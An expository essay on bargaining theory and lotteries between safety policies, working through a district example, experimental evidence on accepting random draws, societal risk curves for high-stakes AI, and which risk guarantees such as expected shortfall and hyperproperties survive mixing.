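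*The probability to reach an agreement as a foundation for axiomatic bargaining* (Bastianello and LiCalzi, 2018) does not even require that parties can rank lotteries. In its simplest version, a mediator estimates how likely each party is to accept each proposal and recommends the one that both are most likely to accept. If the two decisions are independent, she multiplies the probabilities, which again gives a product rule. Suppose she thinks each side in the district would accept C with probability 0.8 and the fair draw with probability 0.7. The chance of agreement is then 64 percent for C and 49 percent for the draw, so she recommends C. This method is useful for settling a dispute, but it favors proposals that people readily accept, even when another would serve them better.

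### How caution changes the terms

A draw may still work if only one side dislikes it. Suppose the factories weight probabilities with γ = 0.61 and the residents follow expected utility. The fair draw is worth 0.536 to the factories, less than C. Raising the probability of B to 0.55 gives the factories better odds to offset their caution. The draw is then worth 0.557 to the factories and 0.56 to the residents, so both prefer it to C.

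Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, found a similar effect within expected utility, where a more risk-averse party has a more concave utility function. Earlier results showed that risk aversion is a disadvantage under the Nash solution when parties bargain over riskless outcomes. Roth and Rothblum showed that a party bargaining over risky agreements may need better terms to compensate for the risk. For games with a riskless disagreement outcome, they worked out when risk aversion helps, harms or makes no difference.

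All three effects can occur in the district. If the factories' association becomes more risk-averse, it values the policies between no agreement and B more highly relative to a gamble on B. With its utilities for no agreement and B fixed at 0 and 1, its utility for A might rise from 0.2 to 0.3 and its utility for C from 0.55 to 0.61. The Nash lottery then gives the factories their favorite policy, B, with a probability of 41 percent instead of 50, because losing the draw is now less bad for them.

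The opposite happens if the old manual dispatch is worth 0.3 to the factories, more than policy A. Greater risk aversion lowers the value of A, say from 0.2 to 0.1, while manual dispatch and B stay at 0.3 and 1. The probability of B in the Nash lottery then rises from 69 to 74 percent, because the factories need a higher chance of B to prefer the lottery to manual dispatch. If A were worth the same to the factories as no agreement, their risk aversion would not affect a lottery between A and B.

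These results do not always hold when parties depart from expected utility. According to Volij and Winter, Zvi Safra and Itzhak Zilcha found in 1993 that greater risk aversion has no consistent effect on the Nash solution for a wide family of other preferences. In one of their examples, a party loses when its opponent becomes more risk-averse.

*The effect of decision weights in bargaining problems* (Köbberling and Peters, 2003) separates two sources of caution in rank-dependent utility. *Utility risk aversion* comes from a concave utility function, and *probabilistic risk aversion* comes from a convex weighting function. The paper shows that, for a large class of bargaining problems, a party gains if its opponent has more utility risk aversion but loses if the opponent has more probabilistic risk aversion. This holds under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and others that respond in a regular way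 to changes in the options. An opponent with a concave utility function is satisfied sooner, while one that discounts its chances may insist on better ones.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky draw between A and B shows the same contrast. When both sides weigh gambles by expected utility, the factories have a 50 percent chance of getting B. If the factories' utility for A rises to 0.3, their chance falls to 47 percent. If they keep their original utilities but weight probabilities with Tversky and Kahneman's function (γ = 0.61), their chance rises to 55 percent. This function is not convex everywhere, but it underweights probabilities close to one half.

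The Nash rule is less predictable. With the same weighting function for the factories, the Nash product is highest when they have only a 27 percent chance of getting B. The factories overvalue small chances and count this one as 30 percent, which works against them under the Nash rule. The lottery is worth 0.79 to the residents but only 0.44 to the factories, who would do better under C. With other weighting functions, a cautious party can gain under the Nash rule. Parties who expect to weight probabilities therefore have a reason to prefer the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, at least for choosing the odds of a draw.

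Köbberling and Peters also consider parties who misreport their attitudes. In the district, the factories could pretend to discount their chances to raise the probability of B from 50 to 55 percent.

The effect of caution also depends on what pushes the parties to agree. Volij and Winter study parties who alternate offers until one accepts. If the parties want to agree because they are impatient, the results match those of their Nash analysis, and when both parties are cautious in the dual theory, greater caution does not change the outcome. If they want to agree because talks might break down after each refusal, a more cautious party gets less.

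Suppose a party treats a probability p as p² and values money linearly. It prefers a share x now to a share y after another round, which it reaches with probability δ, if x > y × δ². Taking square roots gives √x > √y × δ, the rule that a party maximizing expected utility would follow if its utility function were the concave function √x. Volij (2002), in *A Remark on Bargaining and Non-Expected Utility*, shows more generally that in such a game, parties who consistently stick to their plans behave just like parties who maximize expected utility. An observer would therefore be unable to tell from their offers how they value the lottery itself.

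Dagan, Volij and Winter (2001), in *The Time-Preference Nash Solution*, propose a version of the Nash solution that is based on patience and puts no restriction on attitudes to risk. The experimental evidence does not settle which version describes real negotiations. Volij and Winter say that experiments by Murnighan, Roth and Schoumaker (1988) mildly support the idea that risk aversion is a disadvantage. But the participants bargained under a strict deadline and so risked breakdown, and in that case expected utility and the dual theory both predict an effect of risk aversion in the same direction.

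### When the probabilities are uncertain

So far, everyone has known the probabilities. But a party may doubt that a draw is fair, or an agreement may depend on an event whose probability nobody knows, such as a recession. *Choquet expected utility* represents such doubts with a *capacity*, which assigns each event a number between 0 and 1. If one event includes another, it never gets the smaller number, but the numbers for an event and its opposite don't have to add up to 1. When there are two possible results, the better one is weighted by the capacity of the event that produces it, and the worse one gets the remaining weight.

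Suppose a machine that neither side has inspected will choose between A and B. Each side assigns a capacity of 0.4 to "the machine picks A" and 0.4 to "the machine picks B". The residents and the factories each value the draw at 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.52, so both prefer C, even if they would follow expected utility when probabilities are known. Each side acts as if the probability of A is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6 and assumes the worst, so the residents use 0.4 for A and the factories use 0.4 for B. If both could inspect and trust the machine, each would value the draw at 0.6 again, so a draw that both sides can verify would solve the problem without changing the agreement.

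Driesen, Lombardi and Peters (2016), in *Feasible sets, comparative risk aversion and comparative uncertainty aversion in bargaining*, apply this model to parties who divide one unit of a good and can agree on a different division for each state of the world. They assume concave utility functions. If the capacities are convex, which expresses aversion to uncertainty, the set of possible outcomes is also convex. The proof requires a good that can be divided in any proportion, so it doesn't apply to a short list of policies like the district's.

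Too much confidence can leave gaps even when the good is divisible. In an example by Driesen and colleagues, both parties give one state a capacity of 0.9 and the other a capacity of 0.5, for a total of 1.4. Each party wants to receive the whole good in the first state. They can reach (0.9, 0.5) or (0.5, 0.9), but not the midpoint, (0.7, 0.7).

Driesen and colleagues show that aversion to known risks and aversion to uncertainty also have opposite effects under *monotonic* bargaining rules, where no party loses when the set of possible outcomes grows. They count the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule as monotonic. A party gains if its opponent becomes more averse to known risks but loses if its opponent becomes more averse to uncertainty, because a more uncertainty-averse opponent needs more of the good to reach the same satisfaction.

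The Nash solution is again an exception. In another of their examples, two parties each start with a value of 5/8. When the first becomes more uncertainty-averse, its value falls to 1/2 and the other party's rises to 3/4. The first party would prefer the original agreement, which it would value at 9/16 under its new preferences.

### Asking about the actual lottery

The models disagree about what caution does to the terms, and small differences in γ can decide whether a lottery is worth having. Negotiators can avoid most of these difficulties by asking the parties about the lottery itself:

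1. Use the agreed bargaining rule to find the best deterministic agreement, such as policy C.
2. Use the parties' utilities to find a promising lottery, and treat it as a suggestion.
3. Tell each party which policies the lottery may select, with what probabilities, how and when the draw will take place, and how long the result will last.
4. Ask each party separately whether it prefers the lottery or the deterministic agreement. If any party ranks the lottery lower, drop it and adopt the deterministic agreement.

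Parties can answer the questions without utility numbers or a theory of how people weight probabilities. Their answers also reveal burdens that the utilities of A and B leave out. A factory that needs months to plan its shifts might accept a draw held in spring but refuse the same draw just before winter, because it can't plan until it knows the result. If a party refuses because of the risk, a schedule that alternates between policies may offer a similar average without a draw. Surveys and experiments are needed to find out how often people refuse lotteries, especially where safety is at stake.

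If the negotiators ask only once, a party has no reason to lie at the final step, because refusing a lottery it prefers would only get it the deterministic agreement instead. If the negotiators respond to a refusal by offering better odds, each side can refuse in the hope of a more favorable lottery. But asking only once can miss a good agreement. If the factories honestly refuse a fair draw because they undervalue an even chance, the district will adopt C and never discover that both sides would have accepted a draw with a 55 percent chance of B.

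## Whether people accept lotteries where safety is at stake

Experiments and surveys give some idea of whether people accept a lottery when asked, and how their answers vary with the stakes, the odds and the wording of the question.

### Dividing lottery tickets

In 1979 the economists Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf had pairs of people bargain over how to divide lottery tickets. Each player could win their own cash prize, and a player with 40 percent of the tickets had a 40 percent chance of winning it and otherwise got nothing. If the two failed to agree, neither got anything. This design makes utilities easy to observe. If getting nothing has utility 0 and getting the prize has utility 1, a player who follows the expected utility rule values 40 percent of the tickets at 0.4.

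Roth and Malouf (1982), in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, describe games in which pairs of players bargained over how to split lottery tickets. Players with equal prizes of $1 split the tickets equally. In another game, one player could win $1.25 and the other $3.75. The eight pairs in which each player knew only their own prize stayed close to an equal split, with an average gap of 2.5 percentage points. Among the 11 pairs who knew both prizes, the player with the smaller prize got 34.6 points more on average, short of the 50-point gap that would have made their expected winnings equal.

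The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules give each player half the tickets in both games, because a larger prize only changes the scale of a player's utility. People who know the prizes evidently also care about how the money is split. They favour equal money even without a lottery. In a 1975 experiment that Roth and Malouf review, ten pairs divided 60 poker chips worth one cent each to one player and two cents each to the other. Every pair gave the first player 40 chips and the second 20, so each took home 40 cents.

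*Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) describes two further experiments with lottery tickets. In one, the prizes were stated in chips, and players who knew how many chips their opponent could win, but not what the chips were worth, again tended towards equal chances of winning. In the other, first reported in *The Role of Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Murnighan, 1982), one player could win $20 and the other $5. The agreements depended mainly on whether the player with the smaller prize knew both amounts, and talks failed more often when players did not share an understanding of who knew what.

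So the district could still have trouble agreeing to a draw with the "correct" odds. If the residents learn that policy B would earn the factories ten times as much money as policy A would save the residents, they may ask for more than an even chance of A, even though neither side's utilities have changed.

These experiments do not show that people like lotteries, because the players could not choose to divide the prizes with certainty. *Cooling-Off in Negotiations* (Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz, 2008) compared lottery tickets with cash in a large internet experiment. One person proposed a division, and the other could accept it or leave both with nothing. People rejected unfair offers less often when the stakes were tickets for several large prizes, and a 24-hour wait reduced these rejections further. But the researchers used tickets to imitate high stakes, so the size of the prizes may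 explain the difference just as well as chance does.

### Bargaining over a risky sum

In *Bargaining with a Residual Claimant* (Embrey, Hyndman and Riedl, 2014), 48 students at Maastricht University bargained in pairs over a sum of money whose size they would learn only after agreeing. The sum averaged €20. One member of each pair received a fixed payment and the other kept whatever was left, so only the second bore the risk. Pairs who did not agree within four minutes got nothing.

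| Possible sums, equally likely | Average fixed payment, if agreed | Talks that failed |
|---|---|---|
| €20 | €10.16 | 4.2% |
| €16, €20 or €24 | €9.68 | 6.2% |
| €16 or €24 | €9.61 | 14.6% |
| €12, €20 or €28 | €9.09 | 10.4% |
| €12 or €28 | €8.80 | 18.8% |

The players who bore the risk obtained compensation for it, but more talks failed as a result. Embrey and colleagues attribute the failures to competing ideas of fairness. When there was no risk, both sides thought a payment of just under €10 was fair. For the riskiest sum, the average payment considered fair was €9.58 among those who would receive the fixed payment and €8.06 among those who bore the risk.

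In later sessions, the player who bore the risk first chose which of two sums to bargain over. Two-thirds of the choices were for the safer sum. The exception was the choice between a certain €20 and a sum with three possible values, where slightly more than half chose the risky sum. One of those values was €20, so the two players could still end up with equal amounts.

A draw between policies A and B has no equal result either, whereas a lottery that includes policy C has one. The experiment offers weak evidence that parties may find a lottery with an equal result easier to accept. Seven of 48 negotiations failed over "€16 or €24", compared with five of 48 over "€12, €20 or €28", although the second sum is riskier. These numbers are small, and the rise in failures is statistically significant only for the riskiest sum in the table.

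### Fair and unfair odds

Both sides bear the risk of the district's draw, so it more closely resembles a game that Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels (2005) studied in *Fair Procedures*. In that game, two players both gain from agreeing, but each prefers a different agreement, as with A and B. One proposes, and the other accepts or refuses. Patterns of acceptance and refusal were similar whether the extra proposal available was an equal division or an unbiased draw. In a second game, a random draw picked the offer, and people accepted a lopsided offer more readily if the draw had been unbiased.

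The first finding is encouraging for the fair draw. The second raises a concern about the bargaining rules, because they often produce uneven odds. For example, the Nash lottery gives policy A a 31 percent chance when manual dispatch is worth 0.3 to the factories. A negotiator sees those odds as compensation for the factories' stronger fallback, but the residents may see a rigged draw and resent the result more if they lose.

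In *Procedural fairness in lotteries assigning initial roles in a dynamic setting*, Grimalda, Kar and Proto (2015) used lotteries to decide who got the potentially better role in a repeated two-person game. People were generally more willing to accept unequal results when they had even a minimal chance of getting that role. A strong party could exploit this by offering a weak one a token chance, so people's acceptance of a lottery does not show that its terms are fair.

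The parties in the district would also have agreed to the draw beforehand, which might make the result easier for the loser to accept. The registered plan for *Mutual agreement and procedural fairness* describes a direct test of this, comparing how often people reject a lottery's result with and without prior agreement. According to the plan, some players will choose an individual lottery over the shared one, so nobody can observe how they would have reacted to losing the shared one. Those who remain may be the people who mind losing least.

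### Grave decisions

People become much less willing to leave a decision to chance when lives depend on it. Keren and Teigen (2010), in *Decisions by coin toss*, ran ten experiments on this reluctance with Dutch participants, most of them students. In the basic scenario, a car accident leaves an old woman and a young man in critical condition, and the hospital has one free intensive care unit. The young man caused the accident, but he has more years ahead. Half of the participants judged which patient had the stronger case, or whether the two cases were equally strong. The other half chose whether to save the woman, save the man, or toss a coin.

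| Decision | Participants | Judged the arguments equal | Chose the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care unit | 119 | 59% | 17% |
| Intensive care unit, judged by fairness | 90 | 76% | 36% |
| Kidney for one of two patients | 152 | 53% | 26% |
| Order of two authors' names | 127 | 42% | 30% |
| Evening at a play or a concert | 159 | 42% | 52% |

In the first three rows, many more people found the arguments equal than were willing to toss a coin. For the two minor decisions, the difference was not statistically significant.

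One variation is especially relevant to safety, because policies usually differ in how likely they are to harm someone and rarely make anyone's death certain. The researchers gave the hospital a second, older unit, so that one patient would have an 80 percent chance of survival and the other 40 percent. This made little difference. Of the 45 participants who read this version, 29 percent chose the coin, compared with 31 percent of the 45 who read the original. But the gap between the two units is much larger than the gap between two policies that both passed a strict safety test, so the result is weak evidence of how people would respond to small differences in risk.

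Other variations did make people more willing to accept a coin toss. In an experiment with 314 students, 23 percent of those who read the original story chose the coin, compared with 48 percent when the two doctors were strong-minded and deadlocked, and 40 percent when a third doctor asked whether anyone had a better idea. In another experiment, 81 people rated a coin toss for a kidney from 0 to 10. The average was 3.7, and it rose to 5.5 if the doctor was distantly related to one of the patients. People seem to tolerate chance when the alternative is a stalemate or a biased judge, which is the situation of parties who must both consent and who trust no arbitrator.

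The wording of the question mattered even more. In groups of 36 to 40 people, 30 percent would "toss a coin" to choose between the two victims, 67 percent would "use a random device" and 78 percent would "give an equal chance" to both. Participants in another experiment ranked the coin as the fairest of four ways of choosing at random, so the objection is not that coins are unfair. Keren and Teigen suggest that people endorse equal chances as an abstract goal but dislike the concrete act of randomizing. Negotiators therefore have another reason to ask about the actual draw, even though the abstract wording would win more support.

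### A lottery for research money

The Health Research Council of New Zealand was the first major government funder to award research grants by lottery, according to Liu, Choy and colleagues (2020), in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*. Reviewers first decide whether each proposal is potentially transformative and viable, and those that pass go into a draw. Liu and colleagues count 394 applications from 2013 to 2019. Reviewers screened out 308, and 56 of the remaining 86 won funding.

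In Liu and colleagues' survey, 63 percent of the 126 applicants who answered the question considered the draw an acceptable way to award these grants, and 25 percent did not. Only 40 percent would accept it for other kinds of grant. *Lottery for research grants backed by New Zealand academics*, an article in Times Higher Education, quotes one supporter who thought the draw no less fair than a reviewer finding some minor reason to reject a great project.

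Opinions depended on how people had fared. Liu and colleagues report that 18 of 23 lottery winners found the draw acceptable, as did three of five lottery losers and 21 of 48 applicants whom the reviewers had turned down. The views of people who entered a draw and lost would matter most for a bargain, but five answers are too few to learn much from. Entrants also faced a limited risk of losing, since every proposal that passed the review in 2016 and 2018 received money.

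*Using lotteries to increase fairness and efficiency in research assessment*, a set of slides by a co-author of the survey, reports that applicants also wanted the funder to exclude ineligible proposals and fund outstanding ones outright before the draw, so that chance would decide only between truly equal proposals. Even people who accept lotteries may want them used only when there is no reason left to prefer one option over another.

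People respond differently to a lottery when it assigns a hazard. Keren and Teigen cite a 1997 study by Oberholzer-Gee, Bohnet and Frey, who asked a large representative sample of Swiss residents how the country should choose sites for nuclear waste. Only 26 percent found a lottery acceptable, and procedures such as negotiation were more widely accepted. The two surveys are hard to compare, because researchers hoping for a grant differ from citizens who might get a waste repository. But the siting question resembles the choice between AI policies in an important way, because in both cases a lottery would impose a risk on people who had not applied for anything.

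### From coins to AI policies

None of these experiments and surveys asked people about lotteries between AI policies. The ticket experiments involved a few dollars and no danger. Keren and Teigen's participants judged hypothetical emergencies as outsiders, whereas the residents and the factories would be deciding for themselves, with months to think and a veto. The New Zealand applicants took part in a real draw, but applicants who lose can usually apply elsewhere, while a district that loses has to live under the same policy every day.

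The findings that recur in different settings are the most likely to carry over. People consider what is at stake for others once they learn it, care whether the odds are even, and resist leaving decisions to chance more as the consequences become more serious. The percentages are much less likely to carry over, because they changed a lot when the experimenters changed a few words.

A more direct study would describe two policies that had passed the same safety test, along with a compromise such as policy C, and ask whether people prefer the compromise or a random draw between the other two. The researchers could vary the difference in risk between those two policies, from none to substantial, to see where support for the draw drops sharply. They should also ask people again after telling them they have lost the draw.

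### Stating a limit on risk

To judge whether two policies are both safe enough, people need a definition of "safe enough". Societal risk curves, which ARIA wants researchers to elicit, are one way to define it. These curves, also called F–N curves or Farmer diagrams, plot F, the frequency of accidents that kill N or more people, against N. Nuclear energy and aviation already use them to assess and manage acceptable risk, and ARIA is interested in adapting them for high-stakes AI.

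A limit can take the form of a line that a policy's curve must not cross:

F(N) ≤ c / Nᵃ for every N

Here c sets the tolerated frequency of accidents with at least one death, and a sets how fast the tolerance shrinks as accidents get larger. Suppose c is 0.01 per year. One policy causes a single death once in 100 years on average, and another causes 100 deaths at once, once in 10,000 years. Both average 0.01 deaths a year. If a is 1, the line allows both. If a is 2, accidents with 100 deaths may happen at most once in a million years, and the second policy causes them 100 times as often as allowed.

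An exponent above 1 thus expresses more aversion to catastrophe than average deaths would justify. Researchers could estimate it by asking how rare accidents of different sizes would have to be for people to accept them. Someone who accepts ten or more deaths once in 1,000 years, but 100 or more only once in 100,000 years, has an exponent of 2. The answers will be rough, because few people have a feeling for such numbers and many overweight small probabilities. F is also hard to estimate for a new AI system, which has no long accident record like aviation's, so its curve must come from a world model. If copies of one system run in many places, a single flaw could also cause failures everywhere at once, which makes the choice of exponent more important.

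### Safety as a limit or as a price

The parties can disagree about what a safety line means. One view is that no gain justifies crossing it. Another is that safety is one good among several, so a party may reasonably accept slightly more risk in return for enough of something else.

One reason for a strict limit is that some of the people at risk, such as hospital patients or visitors to the district, are not parties to the bargain and are not compensated by the factories' profits. A strict limit also stops a stronger party from buying concessions on safety from a weaker one. And many people resist such trades on principle. Keren and Teigen suggest that random procedures are especially objectionable when they involve what psychologists call *protected values*, which people regard as moral obligations and refuse to exchange for other things.

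No policy is free of risk, so a strict limit on risk has to allow some, and whoever set it has already weighed lives against other goods. A strict limit also treats a tiny difference in risk as decisive when two policies fall on opposite sides of it, yet ignores much larger differences below it. A defender can answer that a society may still do better by making this trade-off once, in public, than by reopening it in every negotiation.

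The two views lead to different lotteries. Power lines would run close to capacity for 20 hours a year under policy A, 40 under B and 10 under C. Suppose the operator treats 25 hours as a strict limit on every policy. B is then excluded, and even a 1 percent chance of it would be unacceptable. The Nash lottery over the remaining two policies picks A with a probability of about 17 percent and C otherwise. It is worth 0.63 to the residents and 0.49 to the factories. When the limit applied only to the average over the lottery, the residents had the same 0.63, but the factories had 0.55. The stricter limit hurts the factories because it excludes their favorite policy. This gives them a reason to dispute the number, so the operator should set it before the parties know whom it will hurt.

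If safety is tradable, B stays on the list and the parties subtract a penalty from their utilities for each hour near capacity. Suppose the penalty is 0.0025 per hour for each side, so that 40 hours take away a tenth of what a side's favorite policy is worth. Policy A is then worth (0.95, 0.15) and B is worth (0.1, 0.9), while C and the fair draw between A and B are each worth 0.525 to both sides. At any lower penalty the draw is better than C, and at any higher penalty no draw between A and B beats C for both sides. The parties therefore only need to agree on whether the penalty is above or below 0.0025. But the penalty reflects only how the parties themselves value the risk, and someone would have to add a penalty on behalf of everyone else who bears it.

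The parties can also combine the two, setting a strict limit on risk to protect outsiders and a price for the differences in risk that remain below it. This resembles the New Zealand procedure, in which reviewers applied a threshold and a lottery chose only among the proposals that passed. If every policy on the list met the same strict limit, the lottery would then mainly decide who waits for electricity in a shortage. That is closer to the minor decisions for which people accepted a coin flip than to decisions about intensive care. Negotiators can honestly describe the lottery this way only if the remaining differences in risk are small, and the parties should see those figures before they consent.

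## Which safety guarantees survive mixing

Even if every policy on the district's list meets a safety standard, a lottery over those policies may not, depending on the kind of guarantee the standard requires.

A lottery that draws a policy at the start averages event probabilities and expected costs, just as it averages utilities. A guarantee therefore survives every lottery if and only if the set of acceptable probability distributions is convex, meaning that any weighted average of acceptable distributions is also acceptable.

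| Guarantee that every component meets | Does every lottery over them meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A certain harm never happens on any run | Yes | Every run of the lottery is a run of some component |
| The probability of harm is at most ε | Yes | Probabilities average |
| The expected cost is at most c | Yes | Expected costs average |
| Losses exceed a stated amount in at most 10% of cases | Yes | This is a limit on a probability |
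| The worst 10% of losses average at most c | No | The components can contribute unequally to the lottery's worst cases |
| The variance is at most v | No | Differences between the components' averages add variance |
| At least one of two limits holds | No | The components may meet different limits |
| The same inputs always lead to the same outputs | No | Two components may respond differently |
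| Outputs reveal nothing about a secret | Sometimes | It depends on the draw and on how many runs people observe |

These answers assume that the system follows the selected policy to the end of the run.

### Guarantees that survive

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines a *trace property* as a set of permitted runs. A system satisfies the property if all its possible runs are in the set. Each run of a lottery is a run of one of its components, so if every component satisfies a trace property, the lottery does too. Trace properties include promises that something bad never happens, such as "the system never writes to the network after reading a file", and promises that something good eventually happens, such as "every request gets a response".

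A limit on the probability of harm survives mixing if every policy in the lottery meets it, because the lottery's probability of harm is a weighted average of the policies' probabilities. If harm has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under policy A and 1 in 20,000 under policy B, its probability under a fair draw between them is 0.75 in 10,000. The same argument applies to a limit on expected loss.

Limits on ratios survive too. Suppose the probability of a blackout, given a storm, must be at most 1 percent. Each component then satisfies

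P(storm and blackout) ≤ 0.01 × P(storm)

Both sides average across the components, so the lottery satisfies the inequality too. A limit on average response time per request works the same way, with expected total waiting time on the left and the expected number of requests on the right.

A limit set by a societal risk curve also survives mixing. At each accident size, the lottery's accident frequency is a weighted average of its components' frequencies, so if every component stays below the curve, the lottery does too.

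Dalrymple and colleagues also allow a weaker guarantee, in which an estimated bound on the probability of harm becomes reliable as the verifier uses more computing power. If the estimates for all the components converge, so does their weighted average. When the modelers supply a set of possible world models, the parties can apply these arguments to each model separately.

### The average of the worst cases

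A limit on the probability of a loss does not restrict how large the loss can be. *Conditional value at risk*, also called expected shortfall, accounts for size by averaging the losses in the worst cases, such as the worst 10 percent. Financial institutions and regulators use it to decide how much capital a bank must hold.

Consider a risky policy that loses 100 with probability 1 percent and otherwise loses nothing. Its worst 10 percent of cases consist of 1 percentage point with a loss of 100 and 9 percentage points with no loss, so they average

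(0.01 × 100 + 0.09 × 0) / 0.1 = 10

A steady policy that always loses 10 has the same score. A fair draw between the two policies loses 100 with probability 0.5 percent and 10 with probability 50 percent. Its worst 10 percent of cases average

(0.005 × 100 + 0.095 × 10) / 0.1 = 14.5

The risky policy and the steady policy each keep the average loss in the worst 10 percent of cases within a limit of 10, but a lottery between them exceeds it. Under the risky policy alone, most of those cases involve no loss, which keeps the average low. In the lottery, losses of 10 from the steady policy replace those zero losses and raise the average above the limit.

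In *On the Concavity of Expected Shortfall*, Tselishchev (2019) proves that the conditional value at risk of a lottery is at least the weighted average of its components' values. The two are equal if the components have the same *quantile*, the loss that separates the worst 10 percent of cases from the rest. Here the quantile is 0 for the risky policy and 10 for the steady one.

Tselishchev also proves that taking a share of each loss is never riskier, by this measure, than drawing lots between them. An investor who bore half of each policy's loss would lose 55 with probability 1 percent and 5 otherwise. Her average loss in the worst 10 percent of cases would be 10, compared with 14.5 if she drew lots.

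If losses are never negative, mixing can do only limited damage. We can see this by looking at the lottery's worst 10 percent of cases when every component has a conditional value at risk of at most c.

1. Let aᵢ be the fraction of component i's own cases that fall into this group.
2. If aᵢ is at most 0.1, these cases add at most 0.1c to the component's expected loss. If aᵢ is larger, they add at most aᵢc, because the average loss cannot rise as the group expands to include milder cases.
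3. Either way, they add at most (0.1 + aᵢ)c.
4. The weighted average of the aᵢ is 0.1, so the lottery's worst cases contribute at most 0.2c to its expected loss. Dividing by 0.1 gives a conditional value at risk of at most 2c.

Parties who want the lottery to meet a limit of 10 can therefore require every component to meet a limit of 5. This may exclude useful policies, so calculating the lottery's value directly is better when the full distributions of losses are available.

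### Which risk limits are safe to mix

Weber (2006), in *Distribution-Invariant Risk Measures, Information, and Dynamic Consistency*, gives a general answer for risks measured in money. He looks for limits with two properties. A lottery over two acceptable positions must be acceptable, and a lottery over two unacceptable positions must be unacceptable. Under some technical conditions, a limit has both properties if and only if it takes the form

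E[ℓ(L)] ≤ z

where L is the loss, z is a threshold, and ℓ is a function that never decreases as the loss grows. The limit thus applies to an expected penalty. One direction of the theorem is easy, because expected penalties average. The other direction shows that no other kind of limit has both properties under these conditions.

If the penalty equals the loss, the rule limits expected loss. If the penalty is 1 whenever the loss exceeds some amount and 0 otherwise, the rule is a *value at risk* limit, which restricts how often losses exceed that amount. Weber also shows that conditional value at risk fails at every level strictly between 0 and 100 percent, so averaging over the worst 1 percent of cases instead of the worst 10 percent would not solve the problem.

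His conditions exclude limits on the worst possible loss, because they assume that, for some large sum of money, a position that pays that sum is still acceptable if it carries a small enough probability of any given loss. Such a limit survives mixing anyway, because it holds on every run.

Parties who worry about large losses can choose a penalty that grows faster than the loss. If the penalty is the square of the loss, a risky policy with a 1% chance of losing 100 has an expected penalty of 0.01 × 100² = 100, and a steady policy that always loses 10 has a penalty of 10² = 100. Every lottery over the two also has an expected penalty of 100. A value at risk limit also survives mixing, but it treats a loss just above the stated amount the same as one a thousand times larger.

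*Risk Measures with the CxLS property* (Delbaen, Bellini and colleagues, 2014) studies a related requirement called *convex level sets*. If two positions are equally risky, any lottery over them must be equally risky too. A risk measure must have this property to be *elicitable*, meaning that people can compare forecasts of it by scoring them against actual losses. *Large deviations for risk measures in finite mixture models* (2017) reports that quantiles, the mean and a family of measures based on convex penalties satisfy a similar condition, while expected shortfall does so only under extra requirements.

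Many regulators also want a risk measure to be *coherent*, which requires, among other things, that combining positions never increases their total risk and that doubling every loss doubles the measured risk. Delbaen and colleagues confirm that, among measures that depend only on the distribution of losses, *expectiles* are the only ones that are both coherent and elicitable. Checking an expectile limit m means comparing the expected amount by which losses exceed m with the expected amount by which they fall short of it, giving the excess at least as much weight.

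With m = 10, the risky policy has an expected excess over the limit of 0.01 × 90 = 0.9 and an expected shortfall below it of 0.99 × 10 = 9.9. It passes even if the excess counts nine times as much, because 9 × 0.9 = 8.1 is less than 9.9. Under the same weighting, the steady policy passes because its excess and shortfall are both zero, and the fair draw passes because its weighted excess of 4.05 is less than its shortfall of 4.95.

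### Before or after the draw

A regulator who applies a conditional value at risk limit of 10 before the draw must reject a lottery between the risky and steady policies, although she would accept either policy after the draw. Weber asks, "Why should we reject a position today, if we accept it tomorrow anyway?" He calls a way of judging risk *acceptance consistent* if every position that is certain to be acceptable under it tomorrow is also acceptable today.

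This is a good argument against using conditional value at risk to veto a draw in a single district. It is less convincing for a regulator who oversees hundreds of districts that each hold a separate draw. About half the districts would run each policy, and the worst 10 percent of outcomes across all of them would average about 14.5. If she cares about outcomes across all the districts, the figure calculated before the draw is the relevant one. An agreement that limits conditional value at risk should therefore specify whether the limit applies to the lottery or to the selected policy.

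### Variance and alternative limits

A lottery's variance has two parts:

variance of the lottery = average of the components' variances + variance of the components' means

The second part, the variance of the component means, is positive whenever components with different means have positive probability. If power lines run close to capacity for exactly 20 hours every year under policy A and exactly 40 under policy B, each policy has zero variance, but a fair draw between them has a variance of 100, or a standard deviation of 10 hours.

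This may not matter to the network operator. If she wants the load to stay steady during a run, she needs a limit on fluctuations within each run, which a lottery preserves. If she wants to know in advance how many hours to expect, the lottery makes planning harder. She could then limit the expected squared distance from a fixed number of hours. That distance is an expected cost, so the limit survives mixing.

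Agreements that offer a choice between limits can also fail under mixing. Suppose a policy passes if at most 10 percent of cases have losses above 1, or if at most 1 percent have losses above 2.

| | Losses above 1 | Losses above 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loses 1 with probability 90%, 5 with probability 10% | 10% | 10% | Passes |
| Loses 2 with probability 99%, 5 with probability 1% | 100% | 1% | Passes |
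| Fair draw between them | 55% | 5.5% | Fails |

The draw fails because the policies in it meet different limits. A societal risk curve avoids this by requiring every policy to meet all the limits. *Lambda-quantiles under the microscope* (2026) discusses a similar problem with generalized quantiles, whose probability level varies with the size of the outcome. Unlike ordinary quantiles, some generalized quantiles do not have convex level sets.

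### Guarantees that compare runs

Some guarantees concern how different runs relate to one another, so nobody can check them by examining one run at a time. Clarkson and Schneider call the general class *hyperproperties*. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs, and a system satisfies it if the set of all the system's possible runs is one of those sets.

A lottery's set of possible runs is the union of its components' sets. A hyperproperty, which is a property of a set of runs, therefore survives mixing if it is *union closed*, meaning that whenever two sets of runs satisfy it, their union does too. *Temporal Team Semantics Revisited* (2021) notes that synchronous TeamLTL, a formal language for describing sets of runs, is not union closed. Its properties are closed under subsets, so if a set of runs satisfies one of them, it still does after some runs are removed.

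A union of two policies can violate the requirement to treat like cases alike even when each policy satisfies it. *Canonical Representations of k-Safety Hyperproperties* (2020) describes a standard version of this requirement for information security. In any two runs, the observed outputs must match for as long as the observed inputs match. Policies A and B each satisfy this if they are deterministic and respond only to observed inputs. The lottery violates it because, in the same shortage with the same requests, homes go first if the draw selects A and wait if it selects B.

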